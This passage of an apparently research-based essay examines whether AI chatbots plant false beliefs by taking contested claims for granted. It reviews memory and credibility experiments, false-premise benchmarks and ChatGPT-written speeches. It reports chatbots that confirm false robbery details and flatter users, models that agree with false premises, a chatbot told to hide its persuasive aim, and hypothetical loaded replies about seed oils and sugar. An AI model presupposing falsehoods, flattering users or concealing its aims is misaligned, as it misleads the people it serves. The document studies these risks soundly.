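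Credibility dropped by 12.3 points for "again" and "anymore" and by 6.0 points for verbs like "continue", but the evidence for the smaller drop is much weaker. The data were only about twice as likely if there was a difference as if there was none, which counts as "anecdotal" on the researchers' scale.

The lower scores may not mean that readers distrusted these presuppositions. In the version with "anymore", readers were told that after the Paracas culture had gone, the lines "did not serve as a solar calendar anymore". A hurried reader could easily remember only that the lines did not serve as a solar calendar. The version with a factive verb doesn't have this problem, because "a lot of people are still not aware" denies only that people know. In a follow-up with 204 people, the researchers found that the effect of surrounding context, such as negation, depended on the trigger. They appear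 not to have published a full paper on either experiment. In April 2026, Achimova, one of the researchers, listed the work only among her conference presentations.

These results can be reconciled with the finding by Thoma and colleagues that "again" made messages more persuasive. Thoma and colleagues compared an advertisement containing "again" with one that left out the presupposed information, whereas the Nazca experiment compared presupposing a claim with asserting it. A similar difference can explain why "reveal" was more persuasive than "claim", while a presupposed claim about the Nazca lines was no more credible than a flat statement. A writer vouches for something by stating it outright or by saying that politicians "reveal" it, but not by saying that they "claim" it. So readers may care mainly about whether the writer vouches for a claim, and much less about whether the sentence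 asserts or presupposes it.

There was fairly strong evidence that relevant knowledge made people less likely to accept false information. The data were almost nine times as likely if knowledge made a difference as if it didn't. But this result combines assertions and presuppositions, so we can't tell from it whether knowledge protects people equally well against both.

Giunta and colleagues, by contrast, found that children and adults were more likely to accept false details when they were presupposed. One likely reason is that their participants had seen a video they could check the statements against, whereas most people reading about the Nazca lines had to rely on the writer for the facts. Presupposing a falsehood may therefore make the most difference to people who could have recognized it as false. The user who has only vaguely heard about seed oils might believe the chatbot just as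 readily if it asserted the damage outright.

### Missing an error is different from believing it

People can notice presupposed errors less often and still find them no more credible when they think about them. To ask readers whether the Nazca lines were a calendar, the researchers had to state the claim outright. Some readers may have first considered it then, but all of them had considered it by the time they gave a rating, whether the text had asserted or presupposed it. A difference in scrutiny during reading could therefore disappear from the ratings. Chatbot users usually aren't asked afterwards whether a presupposed claim is true, such as the claim that seed oils have damaged their metabolism.

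It helps to split the process into two steps. If people who catch an error never go on to believe it, then:

*share who end up with the false belief = share who miss the error × share of those who then believe it*

Suppose 100 people read a false claim as an assertion and 20 miss the error, while another 100 read it as a presupposition and 35 miss the error. If half the people who miss the error come to believe the claim, the assertion produces 10 false beliefs and the presupposition about 18.

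But presupposing a claim might also lower the second share. Some of the 35 may have read so quickly that they barely took in the claim, and people can't believe something they never understood. If only a quarter of the 35 come to believe it, the presupposition produces about nine false beliefs, slightly fewer than the assertion, even though far more people missed the error.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a gap in the evidence. The experiments on missed errors measure the first share, but none of the experiments described so far has separately measured the second, which is the subject of the second premise. When people report a barn or some combs a week later, their answers reflect both steps and any tendency to repeat an earlier answer.

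The argument about AI could still hold with nine false beliefs out of 100, but only if the second share is well above zero.

### A decisive test

A decisive test would measure whether the same people know a fact, notice a false claim about it and later believe that claim. Researchers could first test participants on the target facts, mixed in with many unrelated ones. Some weeks later, they would randomly assign each person a text that asserts the false claim, presupposes it or leaves it out. The asserted and presupposed versions should differ as little as possible, and the texts should contain enough other material to hide the study's purpose.

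Half the people in each group would read the text for an ordinary purpose, such as choosing a recipe. The other half would look for errors and correct them in their own words, which would show whether they had noticed and understood the false claim. The study would assign these tasks at random, because comparing people who happened to miss the error with people who caught it would not be enough. Those who missed it may have been less sure of the facts to begin with.

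A week later, a different researcher would ask about the claim in a seemingly unrelated survey. The survey should include a choice that depends on the belief, such as which cooking oil to take home, since people may act on a suspicion they wouldn't state as a belief.

If each person read only one false claim, the researchers would need about 300 people in each group for a good chance of distinguishing a false-belief rate of 18% from one of 10%. Three texts and two reading tasks make six groups, or about 1,800 people.

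The second premise would gain strong support if people who read the presupposed claim for an ordinary purpose believed it more often than people who never saw it, and the checking task removed most of that difference. If checking made no difference, people probably believed the claim because they trusted the writer, not because they failed to scrutinize it. If the ordinary readers were no more likely to believe the claim than people who never saw it, that would be evidence against the premise, at least for a single presupposition.

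## Whether the effect depends on who is speaking, including chatbots

The third premise of the argument is that the first two also hold when the speaker is an AI system. It could be false if people accept presuppositions only from speakers they trust, and they don't trust chatbots. Experiments from around 1980 suggest that trust matters. But most people don't seem to distrust chatbots, and a chatbot's loaded questions can lead people to report things they never saw.

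### A lawyer's questions and a driver's account

The students in Loftus's experiments didn't know who had written their questions or why. In *Leading Questions and Memory*, Dodd and Bradshaw (1980) thought this might explain her results, since the false details arrived "as though they come from heaven". In everyday life, people usually know who is asking and can often guess what that person wants.

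In their first experiment, 106 university students saw six slides of a staged collision and answered 13 questions about it. One question asked the first group whether "anything" on one corner could have blocked Car A's view of the other traffic. For two other groups, "the bushes" replaced "anything", although the slides showed no bushes, and three more questions also presupposed false details. One of these two groups read that the questions came from the lawyer for Car A's driver, who had caused the accident. Two days later, all the students answered direct questions, such as whether they had seen bushes on the corner.

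In their second experiment, Dodd and Bradshaw showed the same slides to 111 high-school students, who then read an eyewitness account of the accident. Two groups read versions that took three false details for granted, such as "the oily pavement" on which Car A skidded. One version supposedly came from a bystander and the other from Car A's driver. The students then said what they had seen in the slides, this time without a two-day wait.

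The table shows the average share of the false details that students reported seeing.

| Experiment | No false presuppositions | Unnamed or neutral source | Suspect source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (lawyer) | 11% | 24% | 14% |
| Eyewitness account (driver) | 19% | 37% | 26% |

The suspect source removed nearly four-fifths of the increase in false details in the first experiment and about three-fifths in the second. In both, students with the suspect source reported significantly fewer false details than those with the unnamed or neutral one, and not significantly more than those who had read no false presuppositions. But a small effect may have remained, which the experiments could easily have missed with fewer than 40 students in each group.

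The lawyer's questions also came with an instruction to "consider the source of these questions", which the other groups didn't get, so the first experiment partly shows the effect of a warning. The driver's account had no such instruction, which makes the second experiment better evidence that people discount a suspect speaker on their own. The driver had been at the accident, whereas the lawyer presumably hadn't, so the students probably doubted the driver's honesty rather than the driver's knowledge.

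Suspicion might have led the students to check the lawyer's details against their memory more carefully, or to disregard whatever the lawyer took for granted. Disregarding everything would have meant ignoring true details too, because the lawyer's questions also presupposed a stop sign and a yellow van that were in the slides. The final questionnaire asked about these and four other real details, and the lawyer's group reported about as many of the six as the other groups did. This fits better with careful checking, but the evidence is weak because nearly everybody remembered the stop sign anyway.

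If suspicion works by making people check what they are told, it should help the seed-oil user less than it helped these students, because they had just seen the slides and she has only a vague idea of what seed oils do.

Dodd and Bradshaw pointed out that earlier research on persuasion had found that people discount assertions from speakers with something to gain. Their own results show that people can discount presuppositions too, but neither experiment had a group that received the false details as assertions, so we can't tell whether people discount presuppositions as readily. If they do so less readily, a distrusted speaker would be more likely to be believed when presupposing a falsehood than when asserting it.

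### Questions drawn from a fishbowl

A speaker who has no basis for what they presuppose can also be a poor source, even if they don't want to mislead anyone. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, studied how people judge whether a questioner has such a basis. The philosopher Paul Grice had proposed that people in conversation expect each other to say only what they have evidence for. Swann and colleagues reasoned that anyone who overhears a leading question will therefore assume the questioner had grounds for asking it.

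They tested this with 155 male students, most of whom listened to recorded interviews with a woman they didn't know. In some recordings, the interviewer looked for signs that the woman was outgoing, for example by asking what she would do to liven up a party. In others, the interviewer looked for signs that she was shy, for example by asking about a time when she had felt left out. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant more outgoing, students who heard only the questions rated the woman 4.98 on average after the first kind of question and 3.77 after the second. Students who heard no interview rated her 4.40.

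The students who heard only the questions could tell that they were slanted, and expected the woman's answers to depend more on the questions than on her personality. They still drew conclusions about her from what the interviewer had asked. So people can notice that a question is loaded and still believe what it implies, if they assume the questioner knows something they don't.

In a second experiment, Swann and colleagues told listeners that the interviewer had drawn the questions from a fishbowl. Listeners then ignored what the questions implied. But the woman's answers still influenced listeners who could hear them, even though the questions had steered her toward particular answers.

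This suggests another way a chatbot could affect a user's beliefs. Suppose it asks her what symptoms the damage from seed oils has caused. She might remember feeling tired last week, mention it, and start to see the tiredness as evidence of damage. If she later learned that the chatbot had no basis for its question, she would still remember being tired. However, the listeners in the experiment were judging a stranger, and people may be harder to mislead about themselves.

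In 1981, Wegner and colleagues found that readers thought worse of a political candidate after a newspaper headline that only asked whether the candidate was linked to wrongdoing, and that the newspaper's reputation made little difference. This seems to conflict with Dodd and Bradshaw's results. One possible reason is that even a disreputable newspaper might have heard something, whereas a lawyer for the driver at fault obviously benefits if there were bushes. The headlines also asked about the wrongdoing openly instead of presupposing it, so they are better evidence about how people treat questions in general than about presupposition.

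### Which kind of source a chatbot resembles

If the chatbot has no information about the user's body, its question about her metabolism somewhat resembles one from the fishbowl. The question isn't random, because it reflects the conversation and the chatbot's training text, but neither contains any information about damage to her metabolism. The comparison would be unfair if she had uploaded her blood tests, because the chatbot would have some evidence to base the question on.

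The effect on her beliefs depends on how she sees the chatbot. If she thinks it is well read and neutral, she may give it the benefit of the doubt, as the listeners did with the interviewer. If she knew that a supplement company had set it up to sell her a metabolism cure, she might treat it more as the listeners treated the lawyer.

A recent experiment similarly compares knowing that a chatbot is an AI with knowing its purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim of persuading them.

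Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 with the AI label, but by only 6.3 when people had seen the instructions. Even without a label, at least 98% of people knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so the label added almost no information. Evidently most of them didn't take "AI" as a warning the way the students took "lawyer". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

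Disclosing the chatbot's instructions halved the effect, a smaller reduction than the lawyer or the driver produced. But the students could check the false bushes against slides they had just seen, whereas an argument for a policy might be good whoever makes it. The disclosure also combined several pieces of information, and people may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot had been told to conceal its purpose. Everyone already knew that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so a user who didn't know this might react more strongly to learning a chatbot's aims.

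Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, and didn't vary whether it asserted or presupposed its claims. Their results therefore help show how much people trust chatbots, but not whether people overlook a chatbot's presuppositions.

### When people check a chatbot's answers

A user who trusts a chatbot can still check what it tells her. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. People could search the web through a button below the answer or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

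Eighty-two people visited a source other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check and more likely to agree with wrong answers. People checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, so their checking wasn't prompted by sensing an error.

People who said they were familiar with a topic were also more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. This is worrying because a vague sense of knowing a subject, such as having half heard that seed oils are harmful, may make the chatbot's claim sound right. But people rated their familiarity after seeing the chatbot's answer, and the answer might have made the topic seem more familiar.

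Yazan and colleagues also gave half the participants a warmer chatbot, which used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" The warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). But it had no significant effect on how many people chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, so the finding on agreement needs replicating.

One of the six questions was which global investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund focused on India. This question contained a false presupposition, because no firm had. The wrong version of the chatbot's answer named BlackRock. The main analyses combine this question with the other five, so they don't show whether people were worse at rejecting a false presupposition than at rejecting an ordinary mistake.

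People probably check claims less in everyday use than they did here, where they earned a bonus for correct answers and had a search button. They also knew exactly which claim to check, because it was the answer to the question on the screen. Someone who reads the seed-oil question, by contrast, is deciding whether she wants tips. Even if she usually checks facts, she might look up the tips but not the claimed damage.

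### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

Almost fifty years after her questionnaire experiments, Loftus helped to test what happens when a chatbot asks similar questions. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, two and a half minutes long. After a round of Pac-Man, the researchers assigned them to four groups of 50:

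- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on an online form.
- The scripted chatbot group answered the same questions from what the researchers called an AI police chatbot.
- The generative chatbot group answered them too, but a language model, GPT-4, also commented on their answers.

Five of the 25 questions presupposed something false. One asked whether there was a security camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Another mentioned "the robber with the tattoo", when none of them had one.

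Everyone then rated on a 7-point scale whether they had seen each false detail, and did so again a week later. The researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side as a false memory. The percentages below are the average share of the five false details that people reported seeing, not the share of people who were misled.

| Group | Immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
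| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

At first, all three sets of misleading questions produced significantly more false reports than the control condition. So people can pick up false details from presuppositions in a chatbot's questions, much as Loftus's students did from a questionnaire.

The comparison between the survey and the scripted chatbot is the most relevant to the third premise, because the questions were the same and only their apparent source and format changed. The difference was not significant (p = 0.59), but the source may still matter. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points fewer false reports with the chatbot to about 14 more. People taking the survey also presumably knew that researchers had written it, and neither group had a human interviewer,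 so the comparison is only between a chatbot and a form.

The generative chatbot produced significantly more false reports than either the survey or the scripted chatbot, but presupposition can't explain the extra effect because the questions were the same. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to confirm false details that people accepted and to contradict people who rejected them, often with added detail. When somebody agreed that there was a camera, it told them they were correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. When somebody doubted that there was a tattoo, it replied that their answer didn't match its records, and that person later reported seeing one.

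The chatbot therefore repeated the false details, claimed to have evidence for them and praised people who agreed. In an interview with *The Atlantic*, excerpted by the APS (an association of psychologists), Loftus said that positive feedback makes people more likely to accept an answer, "true or false". A chatbot that flatters its users might have this effect whether it presupposes a claim or asserts it.

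A week later, only the generative chatbot group still differed significantly from the control group. The gap between them had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16 because false reports in the control group almost doubled. The researchers suggest that people had started to confuse what they saw with what they had imagined or heard about since. The test itself may also have contributed, because its questions had exposed the control group to all five false details before the second test. One question presupposed a detail by asking whether people had seen the robber "pulling out the knife".

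If people accept a chatbot's presuppositions because they trust it, those who trust it most should be misled most. Chan and colleagues found no significant relationship between how trustworthy people considered the AI and how many false memories they formed immediately. But the analysis had 17 predictors and only 200 people, so it could easily have missed a relationship. In the same analysis, people with less experience with chatbots tended to form more false memories, as did people with more experience with AI. The two kinds of experience are probably strongly correlated, which can make their separate estimates unreliable, so neither result is a good guide to who is at risk.

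### False details in a discussion of an article

Many people ask chatbots about things they have read. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) studied this use with 180 people in *Slip Through the Chat*. Each person read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. Afterwards, everyone said which points had been in the original article.

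People who talked with the misleading chatbot falsely remembered the most points. The researchers report that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes that increase as too small to rule out chance. With only 36 people in each group, a real but modest effect would probably be hard to confirm.

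The experiment compared misleading AI with honest AI, and compared conversations with summaries. It didn't compare presupposed falsehoods with asserted ones, so it can't show whether presupposition made the misleading chatbot more effective. A conversation may also hold people's attention longer than a summary, or repeat a false point more often.

The final questions tested what people remembered from the article, not what they believed. Someone could have believed the chatbot's false claim about shoplifting while correctly remembering that it wasn't in the article, or wrongly remembered reading it there while still thinking it was false.

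According to Hedrih, people who had talked with the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in their memories. Perhaps some of them noticed that the chatbot and the article disagreed and couldn't tell which they were remembering. In the robbery experiment, however, the generative chatbot made people more confident in their false memories than the control group was. That chatbot had told people their answers matched the evidence, which could explain the difference.

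### Comparing the same claim from a person and a chatbot

To test whether presuppositions work equally well when a person or a chatbot uses them, researchers could give participants the same false claim from one speaker or the other, either presupposed or asserted. They would then compare, for each speaker, how much more often participants miss the error when the claim is presupposed.

Testing whether the effect of presupposition differs between chatbots and people would need a large experiment. Suppose people miss 20% of asserted errors from either speaker, but 35% of presupposed errors from a person and 27.5% from a chatbot. The effect of presupposition would then be half as large for the chatbot. If each participant met only one false claim, researchers would need about 1,000 people in each of the four groups to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A study with 50 people per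 group could easily miss even a big difference between chatbots and people.

The argument about AI requires only that people miss more of a chatbot's errors when it presupposes them than when it asserts them, and that they believe some of what they miss. Chatbots don't have to be as good as people at getting presuppositions past a listener, so an experiment on whether people miss more presupposed errors could leave out the human speaker. If the true miss rates were 20% for asserted errors and 35% for presupposed ones, about 140 people in each of two groups would probably be enough to detect the difference.

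## What AI answers and follow-up questions take for granted

The fourth premise of the argument is that AI systems presuppose false or contested things often enough to matter. There is good evidence that chatbots do not correct many of their users' false assumptions. There is much less evidence on how often chatbots introduce false assumptions themselves, because the most careful counts come from political speeches that linguists asked ChatGPT to write.

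### Four ways a presupposition can enter a conversation

Suppose a mother is planning a birthday party for her six-year-old son. She has often heard that sugar makes children hyperactive, though controlled experiments have generally failed to confirm this. If she asks a chatbot for a party schedule, it might take this effect for granted and suggest outdoor games after the cake "to burn off the hyperactivity from all that sugar". She wanted to know about timing, so the claim is in the background, and the chatbot alone introduced it.

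A user could also supply the false claim herself, and the chatbot could fail to correct it. Suppose she asks how long a sugar high lasts and the chatbot answers, "Usually about an hour." The answer presupposes that sugar highs are real and adds a detail that makes them sound better established. She already believed in sugar highs, so the answer would strengthen a false belief rather than create one.

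Chatbots also ask questions like the one about seed oils. After giving the mother her schedule, the chatbot might ask, "How long does your son usually take to calm down after sweets?" She will remember plenty of birthday parties that seem to confirm that sweets make him hyperactive, just as feeling tired could seem to confirm the damage from seed oils.

Many apps also display prompts for the user to click, such as "How can I prevent my son's sugar highs?" If a mother clicks this one, it appears in the conversation as her own message, even though the app wrote the question and its assumption that sugar makes her son hyperactive. Dodd and Bradshaw found that people resist false details from a suspect source, but that is little help to a user who seems to be the source herself. Researchers who read the transcript later would probably also attribute the false premise to her.

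### How one claim supports the next

Presuppositions can build on each other over several turns. Suppose the mother reads the schedule, says nothing about the hyperactivity, and asks what she could serve instead of cake. The chatbot lists snacks "that won't set off his sugar sensitivity", which takes for granted that her son in particular is sensitive to sugar. She then asks for a note to the other parents. The chatbot writes one and asks, "Does his school know about his sensitivity too?"

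Over three replies, the chatbot has moved from a general belief about children to treating one boy as having a condition, without ever asserting that he has it. Each presupposition was fairly plausible given the one before, and people accommodate plausible information most easily. To dispute the question about the school, the mother has to go back to the party schedule, where the idea started.

Chatbots are prone to this kind of mistake because they generate each reply from the conversation so far, including their own earlier replies. The mother may have ignored the remark about hyperactivity because she was busy, but the claim is still in the text the chatbot works from.

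*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 AI models respond when a user keeps repeating a false presupposition. Each model answered ten questions about a photograph. The first three described something in it correctly, and the other seven all misdescribed it in the same way, for example by calling a train a bus. On average, the models corrected about 56% of mistakes about what the thing was, 41% of those about features such as its color, and 15% of those about where it was. Some models made noticeably fewer corrections after the first misleading question.

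That decline may be harmless, since a person who has already pointed out that the bus is a train wouldn't necessarily say so seven times. Ma and colleagues also warn that leaving a false premise uncorrected isn't always an error. If someone asks what color the bus is, "blue" may be all they need, just as Bob could leave the martini unchallenged. The experiment shows that false premises often go uncorrected when they are repeated, but the premise stayed the same throughout, so it doesn't show how often models build further claims on one.

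### Political speeches written by ChatGPT

In *Politicians vs ChatGPT*, Garassino, Masia and colleagues (2024) counted presuppositions in eight speeches by Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Nicola Zingaretti, and in eight speeches that ChatGPT wrote in their names. They gave ChatGPT a description of the politician and the rally, along with a few lines from a real speech, and told it to be persuasive.

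The researchers counted only presuppositions they considered potentially manipulative, meaning that the content was questionable or slanted. For example, "the lack of freedom in Italy" would count because it presents a political opinion as a fact, but "the absence of international tourism" wouldn't count in a speech from 2020, when lockdowns had kept tourists away. Two of them searched the texts separately and kept every presupposition that both had marked. They discussed the rest and discarded any they couldn't agree on.

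*ChatGPT for President!* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) repeated the comparison with a newer model and with Elly Schlein in place of Zingaretti. The table gives the main results. Cohen's kappa measures how well two raters agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| | GPT-3.5 study | GPT-4 study |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the AI speeches | July 2023 | February 2024 |
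| Loaded presuppositions in all 16 texts | 388 | 278 |
| Higher rate per 1,000 words | AI speeches | AI speeches |
| Trigger more typical of the AI speeches | Verbs of change | Verbs of change |
| Trigger more typical of the real speeches | Definite descriptions | Definite descriptions |
| Agreement on the trigger (kappa) | 0.83 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.97 |
| Agreement on the purpose (kappa) | 0.52 to 0.85 | 0.43 to 0.78 |

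Based on the published counts and text lengths, the AI speeches in the GPT-3.5 study contain roughly 40 loaded presuppositions per 1,000 words, about twice the rate in the real ones. That gap looks large. The researchers describe the effect as small, but the test they cite compares how the presuppositions were divided among the four politicians, not the overall rates.

The raters agreed well on which trigger produced each presupposition. They agreed less on the presupposition's purpose, such as criticizing an opponent or taking a position. Neither study gives an agreement score for the most important decision, whether a presupposition was loaded. One rater could have marked twice as many as the other without the difference showing in the final list.

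Many of the AI's presuppositions were also slogans. GPT-3.5 used some version of "build a better future" in the name of all four politicians, despite their very different views. In the GPT-4 study, six common verbs, including "build", "defend" and "protect", carried a loaded presupposition 51 times in the AI speeches and 18 times in the real ones, although the AI speeches were about a third shorter. Hearing that we must build a better future probably wouldn't give anyone a false belief. "It is time to regain control of our destiny" is more contentious, since it presupposes that Italy has lost control, but each phrase counts as one presupposition.

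The kind of trigger may also affect how easily people are misled. The best evidence that people miss presupposed errors comes from definite descriptions such as "the combs". GPT-4 used fewer loaded definite descriptions than the politicians did (33 compared with 77), and the difference in speech length doesn't fully explain the gap. It tended to use verbs of change instead, which didn't make claims more credible in the Nazca experiment. So a higher count in the AI speeches doesn't mean that they would mislead more people.

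Both models are now old, and the researchers had asked them for political rhetoric. A human speechwriter imitating Le Pen at a rally would also take contested claims for granted. The studies show that these models could produce many loaded presuppositions, but not how often such presuppositions appear in answers to everyday questions, such as those about birthday parties or cooking oil.

### Measurements of AI interviewers

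Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for ordinary chatbot answers. The closest recent measurements are of AI systems that interview people for research, where a leading question could spoil the data.

*SparkMe* (2026) describes an AI interviewer of the same name and compares its questions with those of another, MimiTalk. The researchers had a separate AI model score each question on how far it avoided steering the participant. Questions lost points for introducing new content, embedding presuppositions or judging an answer. SparkMe averaged 2.96 out of 3 and MimiTalk 2.97, and only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's got the lowest score. One of these five began, "It's interesting that prompt writing has become an important skill for you." This takes the importance of the skill for granted, though the participant may have just mentioned it.

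AI systems can therefore ask fairly neutral questions when their designers want them to. An ordinary assistant has a different job, which may include offering more help or keeping the conversation going. The scores also depend on an AI judge, and they combine presuppositions with other ways of leading a participant. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a newer test of AI interviewers, has the same limitation, because its judge marks a question as leading whether it embeds an assumption or only hints at the desired answer.

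A useful count of what ordinary assistants take for granted would start with a sample of real conversations. Two people would separately list the assumptions in each reply, and the researchers would publish how often the lists matched. Someone else would then check each assumption against the evidence. The researchers would also need to record whether the user had made the claim first and, if so, whether she had typed it or clicked on a suggested question that contained it.

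Studies of false presuppositions should report both the share of presuppositions that are false and the share of replies that contain at least one, because the two can be very different. For example, if 1% of presuppositions are false and the errors are independent, about 26% of answers with 30 presuppositions will contain at least one false one (1 − 0.99³⁰). Most of those errors might be trivial, so studies would also need to measure how important they are.

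### False premises that users supply

Researchers have tested much more thoroughly how models respond when the user supplies the false premise. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* used questions that took for granted that a German politician had done something at a rival party's conference, such as giving a speech or performing a magic show. GPT-4o rejected the premise in 84% of its answers, Llama-3-8B in 16% and Mistral-7B in 2%. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) used about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge to test newer models that work through a problem before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the user's wording was most insistent. Neither range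 measures the effect of presuppositions alone. The overall figures include neutral questions that presuppose nothing, and the most insistent wording demanded an article supporting the claim, so a model may simply have been following instructions. The models are also a year old. But they agreed with false claims more often as the wording took more for granted, as we would expect if presuppositions were part of the problem.

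### Suggested prompts and search suggestions

Search engines were suggesting queries long before chatbots did. *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (Epstein, 2017) describes several experiments, each with 300 people from across the United States, on whether these suggestions influence what people look up. *The Search Suggestion Effect* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) reports that negative suggestions attract far more clicks than neutral ones. The 2018 paper uses "search suggestion effect" for the possibility that carefully chosen suggestions could shift people's searches and, through them, their opinions.

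The clicks are evidence that suggestions affect searches. In 2018, the claim that they also affect opinions was still speculation. A later manuscript, which Epstein (2023) attached to testimony for the US Senate, argues that suggestions can affect both opinions and votes.

Even if that is right, it may not show much about presupposition. A search suggestion is often a few keywords, such as "sugar hyperactivity children", and clicking it brings up a page of results that may contradict each other. "How can I prevent my son's sugar highs?" is a full sentence that presupposes the highs, and it usually gets a single answer, which may presuppose them too. The finding about negative suggestions could still apply. If an app chose its prompts by how often people clicked them, it might favor prompts that take some harm for granted, without anyone planning it.

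Suggested prompts may also influence what people type later. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people tried to make an AI system fail, with the help of prompts suggested by another AI. Twenty-four of them said the suggestions helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined. But six said they became anchored to the suggestions, including one who started to write prompts in a similar style. These are self-reports about ideas for attacks, not beliefs about the world. If the same thing happens elsewhere, a mother who has clicked a prompt about sugar highs might later type a similar one herself.

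Companies could also sell suggested prompts to advertisers. Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025), in *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, work out how such an auction could operate. In their example, someone asks about running shoes, and the platform offers the prompt "I am looking for trail running shoes." Advertisers learn what kind of runner she is from whether she clicks it. Without the prompt, the advertising space in this example is worth $15 on average to the best-placed advertiser. With it, the average value rises to $24 because the platform can match the advertisement to the runner.

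Bhawalkar and colleagues, who all work with Google Research, present this as theory and make no claims about their employers' plans. They note that Perplexity, an AI search company, has tried sponsored follow-up prompts. They assume that a click only reveals what the user already wanted, so their model leaves out prompts that change her beliefs. For example, the prompt "Which shoes will correct my running style?" presupposes that her style needs correcting, and a company selling corrective shoes might pay well to sponsor it.

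### Why AI systems produce loaded wording

AI systems might take false or contested claims for granted because they imitate human writing, agree with their users or follow an operator's instructions. Their training might also reward persuasion. These causes can occur together, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Imitation is the most likely explanation for the ChatGPT speeches. Language models learn from human text, in which politicians often talk about defending borders and building futures. Garassino and colleagues think GPT-4 reproduced phrases typical of political speeches and adapted them to each politician. The repeated slogans fit this explanation, but the researchers couldn't inspect the training text to check. They suggest that OpenAI's efforts to make the model less confrontational could explain why it criticized opponents less. ChatGPT also didn't always match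 the tone of its prompt. In the earlier study, it continued a Macron extract full of self-praise with more self-praise, but a Meloni extract full of criticism didn't have the same effect.

The evidence for agreement with the user is stronger. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked models directly about the positions of German political parties and then asked questions that presupposed the opposite. GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41% of its answers and rejected it in 38%; the rest were unclear. Ignorance can't fully explain this, because even for facts that GPT-4o got right all six times when asked directly, it rejected the false premise all three times in only 53% of cases. It also answered 90% of direct questions correctly when the correct answer was "yes", but only 64% when it was "no".

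Lachenmaier and colleagues compare models' tendency to let a premise pass to the way people avoid contradicting each other to save face. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, likewise use ideas about human conversation to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. There can also be a practical reason to let a premise pass. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking presuppositions poorly makes models worse at answering questions in general.

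However, models don't always agree with the user. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on nine conspiracy theories in November 2024. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" and in 73% of answers to neutral ones. Companies may have prepared their chatbots more carefully for famous conspiracy theories than for sugar highs. The researchers also asked only single questions, and a persistent user might have got the chatbots to agree more often.

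A chatbot's tendency to agree with users explains why it doesn't challenge a user's premise, but not why it would introduce a false presupposition on a subject where the user has expressed no view.

An operator's instructions could do that. The chatbot that confirmed false details about a robbery was following its researchers' instructions. The requested role also strongly affected GPT-4's speeches, which spoke of a Europe that defends its borders when it imitated Le Pen and of defending an open, multicultural Europe when it imitated Schlein. These examples show what instructions can do, but not how often companies give such instructions. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the major assistants' official documentation as of May 2026 and found that the advertising consisted of clearly labeled sponsored units, which in ChatGPT, for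 example, could appear below the answers. Public documentation wouldn't necessarily reveal what a smaller company tells the chatbot on its website.

Of the possible causes, training that rewards persuasion has the least evidence. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters might prefer confident answers that take a lot for granted. Raters might also prefer answers that agree with them, which would make it hard to tell whether the training rewarded persuasion or agreement. None of the studies above compared a model's presuppositions before and after such training.

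Researchers could distinguish the causes by asking several versions of a model the same questions. If the cause is imitation, false presuppositions should already be common in a model that has only learned to predict text. If the cause is agreement with the user, false presuppositions should increase when the user hints at a view. If the cause is the operator's influence, they should increase when the instructions mention something to sell. If they increase after training that rewards changing people's minds, on topics where the user hasn't hinted at a view, that would suggest that persuasion is the cause.

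## Whether this influence is covert and how large it could be

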